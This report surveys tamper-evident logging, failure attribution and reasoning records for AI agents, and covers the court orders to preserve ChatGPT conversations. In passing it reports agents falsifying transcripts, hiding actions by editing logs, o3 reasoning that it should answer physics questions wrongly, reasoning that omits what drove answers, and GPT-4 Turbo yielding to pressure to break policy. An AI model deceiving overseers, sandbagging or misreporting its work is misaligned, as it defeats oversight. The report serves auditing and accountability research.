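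The owner must also declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one is noticeable. A witness that the owner operates counts only as a backup copy.

If the bank sends a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, it has until 10:00 to alter the 09:14 score without leaving evidence. A change made after a complaint the following week would be detectable. Hourly checkpoints would therefore suit most customer disputes. An agent trying to hide its actions may alter the log within seconds, so its records need much more frequent checkpoints.

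### Four designs for AI records

Several recent designs combine these methods. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small software library for tracing a conclusion back to its sources. AIREP focuses on individual decisions and what followed from them.

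*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), a general architecture for signed statements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, published it in June 2026.

| Design | What it binds together | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Overhead | Detection tests |
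|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Proposed action, policy check, approval, execution, effect, context, code and delegation | The blockchain's availability and permanence | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Four kinds of tampering, all detected |
| AuditWeave | Sources, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs | Whoever stores the log | 22 microseconds per event | 2,000 of 2,000 changes detected |
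| AIREP | Decision, instruction, executed action and observed effect | The signer's accepted key and, for the highest rating, a witness | Not measured | Rejected the altered test records |
| SCITT | Any signed statement, with a receipt from a log service | At least one log service's key | No figures | No figures |

The overhead is small. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to each event, on top of the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging takes. They overstate the increase by reporting the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as what the system adds. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder then built a tree and signed its root, but a live system could do the signing in the background. By comparison, Nakrani points out that a single step in an AI workflow typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

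The perfect detection scores mostly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly, as Nakrani acknowledges. AuditWeave caught all 500 deletions in its tests. A chain that loses its last entry is still valid, so presumably either the tests never deleted the last entry or the software kept a separate record of the log's length.

The Agent Flight Recorder results are more useful because they show what each layer contributes. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. A *fork* is a second, internally consistent version of the log that the operator could show to someone else.

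| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped entries | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the final entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. In the bank's example, an edit to the last score would be detectable because each entry is stored with its own hash. Only a root held outside the operator's control made a fork detectable.

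That root doesn't have to be on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 100,000 events, with one root per 100 events, would cost $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They recommend a blockchain mainly for parties that haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. The bank and its vendors can name a witness in their contracts, so they probably don't need a blockchain. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no reason to agree on a witness before July 2026, so a public commitment would have been more useful to them. The bank's customer is in a similar position because she had no say in choosing the witness.

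Agent Flight Recorder omits the model's reasoning because it varies between models, can expose private material, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. Investigators lose important evidence as a result. In the Hugging Face case, the reasoning was the main evidence of the agents' goals.

AIREP's most useful feature is its separate records for events that an ordinary log might merge. For example, "the agent was stopped" could mean that someone decided to stop it, sent the instruction, or saw it stop. AIREP also stores one hash of the authorised action and another of the action that ran, so the hashes differ if an agent gets approval for one payment and makes a different one. The protocol is experimental. An outside developer's verification program matched the expected result in 17 of 18 test cases, and the project attributes the remaining mismatch to an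 error in the expected result.

SCITT is the most general of the four. An issuer signs a statement, a log service checks it against published rules and adds it to an append-only log, and the issuer gets a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The service doesn't need to interpret the statement, and the issuer can submit a hash instead of the content if the content is sensitive. The published standard covers only software supply chains, but several drafts adapt it to agents. In one of them, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the company running the agent signs the records and an independent custodian runs the log.

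### False, missing and rebuilt records

These methods preserve entries as written, whether or not they are true. Suppose the bank's software records "approved by the fraud manager" for a freeze that the manager never saw. It signs the entry, adds it to the chain, and sends a checkpoint to the witness. Every check succeeds, even though the entry is false. A hash chain around the OpenAI agents' transcripts would also have preserved their falsified entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval itself carry the approver's cryptographic signature, so that the software can't invent an approval. This doesn't help with summaries, because a summariser can still sign a sentence that wrongly omits the "not".

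A hash chain does not reveal events that were never recorded. If an agent freezes an account through an old administrative tool that the recorder doesn't cover, the log links the event before the freeze directly to the event after it, and both hashes are correct. Birkholz and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem, in which an issuer registers some of its statements and withholds others.

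An operator who controls both the log and the signing key can also rebuild the chain. In the four-score example, the bank could recompute the hashes, sign the 450 and present a flawless log. Nakrani admits that AuditWeave can't prevent this without an outside anchor, which the library doesn't yet have. A witness that holds the 155 exposes the rebuilt log. But if the bank keeps an accurate log privately and has sent the witness checkpoints from an edited one from the start, the witness has nothing to compare them with.

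### Partial remedies

A component outside the AI system can write the records instead. The bank could give the account-freezing credential only to a gateway, which logs each request before passing it on. The agent then can't freeze an account without leaving an entry, and can't edit the entry afterwards. This protects the record from the agent but not from the bank, which still runs the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest as future work that the gateway run on hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A clerk with another way to freeze accounts would still bypass the gateway.

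Matching the log against another party's records can expose false and missing entries. If the vendor's log contains the summary it sent and the bank's contains the summary it received, the two should be identical. Schneier and Kelsey proposed making such records harder to rewrite by having two machines regularly enter each other's latest hash in their own logs. If the bank and the vendor did this every hour, neither could rewrite last month's log without conflicting with the other's. They could still agree to rewrite both logs, so the customer would get less protection than either company.

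Abak's method for comparing records treats a missing record as missing, rather than assuming that the step went well or badly. It also requires observers to declare whether they are independent of the system that acted. Independence matters for the freeze because the bank's core ledger is much better evidence than a confirmation from the agent, which adds little to the agent's own report.

Sequence numbers reveal when someone has removed a numbered entry, but not when an event was never numbered. Requiring each attempt to be linked to an outcome can catch some of those cases. Kamimura (2026) drafted such a rule for AI systems that refuse to generate content, where a refusal often leaves no trace. Under this rule, the bank would know that records were missing if its log contained 500 requests to freeze an account but only 497 outcomes.

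The log can also include a description of its scope. Every AIREP record has one field for what it covers and another for what it does not. With the same fields, the gateway's entries could list freezes by the agent as covered and those by branch staff as excluded, so an investigator would know to look elsewhere for the staff freezes.

*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of the records that are due and a deadline for each. In its example, a request to disable a software account can be refused or carried out. A refused request requires four records, covering the request, the exact action proposed, the ruling and the refusal. No record of a result is due, because nothing ran. If the system carries out the request, a status report and a final result are also due. The verdict on the records is "complete", "incomplete" or "unknown".

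If the bank must notify a customer within a day of a freeze and the notice is missing, an investigator can call the record incomplete only after searching everywhere the notice could be. If it might be in a mail system that nobody has checked, the investigator should mark the record's completeness as "unknown". That may frustrate a regulator, but a company shouldn't be able to change the finding to "complete" by producing many valid signatures.

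The list of required records has to vary by role, unlike the hashes and signatures. A drafting tool's records should include a first output for every signed report, a scoring tool's should include a human decision or an automatic rule for every score that affects someone, and an agent's should include an outcome for every attempt. Wu and colleagues take the list as given, and an AIREP scope statement is only the producer's own claim. If the bank writes its own list, it can omit the notice to the customer and still get a verdict of "complete". A regulator or a published standard should therefore set at least the minimum list for decisions about people.

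## Experiments on what investigators can recover from logs

Anyone setting minimum requirements for record-keeping needs to know which records help an investigator. Researchers have begun to test this by giving a language model all or part of the record of a failed run and checking whether it finds the fault. The results so far support recording each step's input, which common logging tools leave out by default. Almost all of the tests used agents.

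### Five dimensions and one missing field

Nian and colleagues turned their five audit questions into five dimensions, each with measures that someone can calculate for a particular log.

| Dimension | Question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage: share of relevant actions in the record. Record fidelity: share of the necessary fields that each recorded action has |
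| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record. Total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Was it allowed? | Share of rules that the record can settle. Delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them. Average length of the recovered chain |
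| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection level, from 0 (none) through append-only and hash-chained to 3 (signed). Time needed to verify the record |

Each dimension needs more than one measure because a log can score well on one and badly on another. Suppose an agent makes ten payments, and an investigator needs five fields to reconstruct each one. If the log has an entry for every payment but records only two of these fields, the time and the tool's name, its action coverage is 100 percent and its record fidelity is 40 percent. If it records all five fields for four payments and omits the other six payments, its action coverage is 40 percent and its record fidelity is 100 percent.

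Coverage is hard to measure outside a laboratory, because an investigator can't tell from a log of four payments that ten were made. Nian and colleagues count a run as auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on each dimension, but they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

Their proposition about missing fields has a short formal statement. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that rule $\pi$ needs, and $L$ the record. If some field $f$ in $F_\pi$ is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, then

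$$\pi(L) = \bot$$

where $\bot$ means that the record can't settle whether anyone broke the rule. Even a log that names the approver of every payment can fail on a rule that requires prior approval. If it never gives the time of the approval, a manager who approved a payment in advance looks the same as one who signed it off the next morning.

The proposition is slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. Suppose payments need prior approval and must also stay below €1,000. A logged payment of €5,000 breaks the rule whether or not anyone approved it, but under the proof, the case counts as undecidable because the approval field is missing. With a rule like this, an auditor who is missing a field can never confirm compliance but can sometimes still find a violation.

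### The evidence in "Auditable Agents"

Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three of their own tools. One scans source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

The paper acknowledges that these findings are only a proxy for auditability, based on the argument that a program which doesn't check its inputs can't produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the connection is loose because a program can be insecure and still keep detailed logs, or secure and keep none. The raw count may also include many false alarms. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting marked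 615 of them as probable false alarms. Of the 617 findings in the six projects, 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

Another tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules, and writes a signed record. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99 percent of them. A language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. These results are good evidence that recording calls before they run adds little delay, but they don't show whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the records. The records still identify only the immediate caller, not the chain of people and agents behind it.

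The remaining tool addresses missing logs. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the tool attributed 82 to 87 percent of tokens correctly. When the team removed all agent identities, it measured agent-level accuracy instead of token-level accuracy. The tool scored 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods.

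The two results use different measures, so the large drop between them can't be attributed entirely to removing the names. If the agent-level measure only required picking the right agent out of four to six, guessing would score 17 to 25 percent. The other methods scored far below that, so the measure must be stricter. Even so, a method that fails about three times in four can't support a finding of responsibility. It also works only if the operator planted the patterns beforehand, and an operator who plans that far ahead could have protected the log.

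Nian and colleagues say they haven't carried out a complete audit of any single system. Their three results show that parts of such an audit are feasible, but not which records an investigator would use in practice.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure-attribution benchmarks address that question more directly. An investigator, usually a language model, receives the log of a failed run and has to name the responsible agent and the decisive step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

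In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two box-office rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the two lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so the final answer at step 19 was five instead of six. The table from step 12 was correct, so to trace the error to step 16, an investigator has to compare what that step received with what it did.

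The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems and introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that it contains 184 logs, which human experts labelled over several rounds. Algorithms assembled the agent teams behind 126 of the logs, and the other 58 come from one hand-built system. In 2025 the best method identified the agent that caused the failure in 53.5 percent of cases and the step where the failure was caused in only 14.2 percent, while some methods did worse than guessing.

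Results have improved much since then. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. It finds the right agent in 72.3 percent of the 184 cases and the right step in 52.7 percent, which is among the leading results. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the right step in 55.2 percent of cases from the algorithm-built teams but 29.3 percent from the hand-built system, or about 47 percent overall.

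Much higher figures come from tests with planted errors, where researchers insert a mistake into a run and so know exactly where it is. The gap between planted and natural failures is large:

| Method | Failures | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 300 with planted errors | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | 6,257 with planted errors | 90.9% |
| RecordRoute | 126 natural failures from Who&When | 37.5% |
| RecordRoute | 218 natural failures from the TraceElephant benchmark | 27.1% |

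In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It still found 86.8 percent of the planted errors when the team masked the content words, so it can hardly have been relying on the substance of the task. It may have learned what planted errors tend to look like. On agent software absent from its training data, it found 49.0 percent of planted errors, while a rule that always picks the last step found 49.4 percent. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a vendor's accuracy figure if it was measured on planted errors.

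On natural failures, these tools are better at narrowing the search than at identifying what caused the failure. RecordRoute's top three candidates included the responsible step in 78 percent of the Who&When cases, and DeFA came within three steps of it in 72 percent. A short list like that could save a human investigator hours, provided the investigator checks more than the first candidate.

### Which extra records helped

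Who&When's logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a developer can't reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21 percent of Who&When's cases. They built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, to measure the effect of the missing material. It includes each step's full input and output, tool logs where available, and general information about each run, such as the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design.

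They then removed parts of the record and asked the same AI investigator to try again. In the last row, the investigator could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and general information | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and general information | 66% | 30% |
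| All of these, plus reruns | 67% | 33% |

Inputs alone added six points to step accuracy and general information added two, but together they added 13. This makes sense because an investigator who sees what an agent received also needs to know what its job was before calling its response a mistake. Replay added only about three points, which is six or seven cases out of 220. It may be more useful in a dispute over one decision, where the investigator already knows which step to test.

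This is the most direct evidence so far about what a log should contain. OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording inputs opt-in, so a company that keeps the defaults won't have the inputs, which helped most here. But a 30 percent success rate is low, and the investigator in this test knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy fell to 26 percent.

Part of the improvement on Who&When came from organising the log better. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding information, the older Claude Sonnet 4 went from 21 to 48 percent on the algorithm-built teams. The newer Opus 5 gained only two points, presumably because it could already identify the structure. Adding a map of which agent had used whose work raised Opus 5 from 49 to 52 percent, and letting the model build the map and explore it step by step raised it to 55.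 *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar benefit from removing unlikely steps before the analysis, which raised step accuracy by about eight points to 50 percent.

In Bakish and colleagues' work, a language model had to infer the map of dependencies from the text. If a system recorded its dependencies as it ran, using something like PROV's *used* relation, investigators wouldn't have to infer them. These records would still only narrow the search for a cause, since a dependency doesn't prove a cause, as *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) warns.

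Extra records can also be useless. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents that look for the root cause of faults in data systems. In ten cases, the researchers withheld the build and test log and the list of recent changes, but still told the agents exactly which test had failed. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 43 to 42 percent. Even without the log, the agents rarely opened the incident reports. Ten cases are too few to rule out a small effect, but the results suggest that a precise description of the failure can replace a long log, and that some investigators won't read everything a company stores.

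### Disagreement about the decisive step

Accuracy figures depend on each failure having a correct answer, and experts don't always agree on one. When Chen and colleagues' experts labelled the runs independently, their agreement was 0.64 on the decisive step and 0.72 on the responsible agent, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) responds with a benchmark that keeps several expert views of the same failure.

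Some of the disagreement is about responsibility rather than facts. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent responsible for checking facts misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the check failed. If an AI-drafted police report contained a false statement that the officer should have caught, this rule would make the officer's signature the decisive step, while Deng and colleagues' definition would pick the model's false sentence. Investigators can't use a log to choose between these rules, but a good log would show who had the duty to check and whether they could see the source.

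### Recorded dependencies and repeated work

Finding a fault often means redoing the work that relied on it. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, argues that an agent can reach the right result and still leave an institution unable to justify or correct it. He distinguishes three kinds of provenance:

- *Decision provenance* identifies the rules and facts that governed a decision, as opposed to material the system merely retrieved.
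- *Execution provenance* connects each task to evidence that someone other than the agent can check.
- *Change provenance* shows which decisions and tasks depend on a rule or fact that has since changed.

Salas built a system called MATRIX that records all three and tested it on workflows he had written himself. The test of change provenance used a six-task process for approving a new supplier. After all six tasks were complete, a new privacy rule changed the evidence required for one of them. MATRIX used the recorded dependencies to repeat only that task. The comparison system had no dependency records, so it repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated three tasks and the comparison system repeated 18. Both systems followed the new rule in the end.

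The sixfold saving follows from the design, because one task in six depended on the rule and Salas had the comparison system rerun everything. The saving would have been smaller if four tasks had depended on the rule. Salas also told both systems about the change, whereas a real organisation would have to notice it. The test does show that recorded dependencies can limit a correction to the work that needs it.

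The decision test is more informative. In all 15 runs, an ordinary system that retrieved documents and acted on them chose the expected action, but in six it cited a document that had no authority over the case, such as a research note. Scoring only the outcomes would not have revealed this. Another version checked which documents applied whenever the model signalled that a case needed it, and this version cited no documents that lacked authority.

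Salas also applied a fixed definition of a "complete" file to 30 files that AI agents had prepared and reviewed without seeing that definition. The check blocked all 23 incomplete files, but it also blocked all seven complete ones, so its 77 percent accuracy was just the share of files that were incomplete. A regulator who writes a list of required records for one kind of company should test it on files from another kind before making it compulsory.

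### What benchmark scores had hidden

Companies often choose an agent by its benchmark score, but the logs behind that score can lead to a different judgement of the agent. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. Their score reflects how often an agent succeeds at the same task five times in a row.

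AI judges read the logs to find tasks that the benchmark might have marked wrongly, and the researchers then checked each by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the marking. Removing these tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The models had therefore averaged about 1.6 percent on the 25 faulty tasks, so nearly all of their consistent successes came from the other 25.

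The team began its search with tasks that almost every model had failed, and removing hard tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty. But manual checks found a specific fault in each task, and another group had independently reported many of the same ones.

Reading the logs also revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the scores. On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated airline customer pushed the agent to break company policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an evaluator needs the full instructions an agent received to tell whether it cheated, which is another reason to log inputs.

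### Does recorded reasoning show why a system acted?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can keep that text. The text can supply the explanation that an event log lacks, but only to the extent that it matches what influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, evidently because of the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent.

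With rates like these, silence in the reasoning is weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model relied on an applicant's nationality. The model admits such things a quarter of the time, never confesses falsely, and in this case its reasoning doesn't mention nationality. The chance that it relied on it is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.75}{0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.43$$

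so the clean-looking reasoning has moved the estimate only from 50 to 43 percent. An admission would have settled the matter. Investigators should therefore treat recorded reasoning a little like a witness statement, which is more useful for what it concedes than for what it leaves out.

Newer concerns come from how companies train models. During training, a grader scores the model's work, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. If the grader can also read the model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave out anything that would lower its score. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally given graders access to the reasoning in part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's analysis and notes that a similar mistake by Anthropic affected 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

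OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect, and Redwood mostly agrees. Its reviewer puts the chance that the models learned to suppress signs of power-seeking goals or other worrying material at roughly 3 percent. Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The reviewer warns that other parts of training may matter more. Companies train new models partly on the output of older ones, which can pass on unreliable reasoning, and training on final answers can change how a model reasons in writing. An investigator who relies on stored reasoning would therefore want to know how the developer trained that particular version, which is possible only if the log records the exact version.

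The argument for keeping an agent's reasoning is practical. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the reasoning often reveals the agent's intentions before any action does. In one case they cite, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it would be penalised for scoring too high on physics questions, so it should answer some of them wrongly. From its score alone, the model would have seemed bad at physics. The reasoning was similarly useful in the Hugging Face case.

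### Structured reasoning records

Stored reasoning is hard to search because its wording varies from model to model. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose that the agent instead use fixed fields at each step to record its intent, what it concluded from the result, how that changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following. A company could then measure how often its agents change plan after the first step, or find what usually precedes a wrong diagnosis.

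Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that investigates a database failure. It checks a network component, finds that one of three machines isn't responding, and revises its plan. In one run it might make that check because it is working through the system layer by layer, and in another because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool call and its result would be identical in both runs. They argue that nobody can reliably recover the agent's reason afterwards, so the agent has to state it at the time.

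The weakness of this argument is that the agent supplies the reason. Its proponents concede that the agent may invent a justification or fill the field with something plausible but uninformative. They reply that doctors' notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, and that both professions rely on them for review. The comparison is partly fair, but a judge is accountable for a false opinion and an appeal court can question it, while an agent faces nothing similar.

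A better approach is to check the parts of an agent's account that can be verified. Separate programs, which the agent can't alter, record its tool calls, system commands and file changes. After the run, another program compares these records with the agent's account and scores how well they match. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The comparison catches false statements about actions but can't confirm a stated motive. To test the motive, an investigator could replay the step without the factor the agent cited and see whether the decision changed.

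### What these tests leave open for scores and summaries

For agents, the tests support keeping each step's inputs, the agent's instructions and tools, and the links between steps. The same records may not be enough for systems that interpret or analyse. The survey by Wang and colleagues included only studies of systems that contain a language-model agent. A benchmark for identifying which of 30 steps went wrong also has little relevance to a fraud model that produces one score in one step.

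The finding about inputs probably carries over to interpretive systems, since investigators can detect an omission only by comparing the output with the source. How much each further record adds is an open question. Researchers could test this on police reports where a known error entered in the transcript, the AI draft or the officer's edits. They would give investigators the signed report and the recording, then add the first draft, the officer's notes and the links to the audio in turn. Counting how often investigators identify the stage where the error entered would show whether California was right to require the first draft but not the later edits.

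Analytic systems need a different experiment, because the disputed step is often how a person used the system's output. In the nH Predict case, whether a physician deferred to the prediction matters more than which step was faulty. Researchers could recruit reviewers, tell some to follow the prediction and others to ignore it, and ask investigators to tell the two groups apart from the records. Some investigators would see only the denials, while others would also see the approvals and the provisional decision each reviewer made before seeing the prediction.

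Both experiments should use human investigators, because a lawyer or a regulator has less time than a language model to read a long log. They should also include questions with no agreed answer, such as how many days of care Gene Lokken needed, and not only benchmark questions with a known answer, such as the one whose correct answer was six films.

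## The cost to privacy: the court order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The experiments on logs favour keeping each step's full input. For a chatbot, that means keeping whatever people typed, including details of their debts, illnesses and business plans. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company thought the conversations might contain evidence.

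### Two orders, one to keep and one to hand over

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers followed (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers say that OpenAI trained its models on millions of their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduces some of those articles for users. Users' conversations are the obvious place to look for these copies.

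OpenAI normally stores a conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence, declined to make the company keep everything. But on 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

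*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang said the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

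The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also continue preserving conversations from accounts linked to almost 90 named web domains, most of which sound like news sites.

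In November 2025 Wang issued a second order, which told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had adequately balanced privacy against relevance (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026)). The sample was separate from the deleted conversations that OpenAI had set aside, which the company said in October 2025 it was not handing over to anyone.

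### Were the deleted conversations different?

OpenAI (2025) argued in its objection to the first order that keeping more conversations would add nothing, because it already had tens of billions and both sides accepted that they could only analyse a sample. The company also said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994 percent of the extra data was irrelevant to their claims.

Wang answered with a hypothetical, which she repeated in her order of 16 May. A user who had found a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete everything. The evidence would then disappear faster than ordinary conversations.

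Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain a copied article, and users delete 60 percent of those 100 but only 10 percent of the rest. About 900,000 conversations remain, and 40 of them contain an article, so the rate in the remaining data is 44 per million instead of 100. A larger sample of the remaining conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

OpenAI objected that there was no evidence that users were deleting conversations to cover their tracks. That was true, but any such evidence would have been in the data OpenAI was deleting. Stein called the theory a "permissible inference" when he upheld the order in June (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025)). Comparing samples of deleted and retained conversations was the sensible way to settle the question, and in August Wang approved a plan to sample the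 deleted ones, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). The publishers later described the results in a court filing, but they are blacked out in the public copy.

OpenAI had a much better argument about the API, because API customers can't select individual logs to delete. The theory that users would delete logs to cover their tracks therefore doesn't apply to them. Judge Wang kept the API under the order anyway.

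In October 2026 OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, 1.2 per million, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000. The publishers dispute the sample, saying OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched articles from the web. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the training was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

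### Burden, and whose privacy

OpenAI said that complying fully with the first order would take a great deal of engineering time. One of its engineers declared in May 2025 that the company had no way to search a large set of conversations for particular content. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that the engineer's statement was false (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say the same engineer's later testimony revealed that OpenAI had a collection of 78 million conversations it had already de-identified, along with tools for searching such data.

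The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to count the deleted records against it by finding that complete logs would have shown substantial copying. OpenAI denies hiding evidence and says the publishers want users' conversations that have nothing to do with the case. If the publishers are right, the burden was much smaller than the court had been told. The court seems not to have ruled on the motion by early November.

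OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that might contain Times text, along with general statistics on how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers refused, and Wang also rejected the idea, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A Times spokesperson said that OpenAI itself was anonymising the conversations, that a protective order covered them, and that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" (Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote the conversations.

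The Times's claim is too strong, because software can remove a name and a phone number, but someone who describes her divorce, her rare illness and her job in a small town may still be recognisable. OpenAI's alternative also had a serious flaw, because whoever chooses the search terms decides what the other side can find. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators were also chosen by searching, and they covered only about 30 percent of the activity. Wang's decision looks reasonable given what she knew at the time. Still, by OpenAI's count, the publishers received more than 800,000 conversations for every verbatim copy.

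### Anyone who can reach the record

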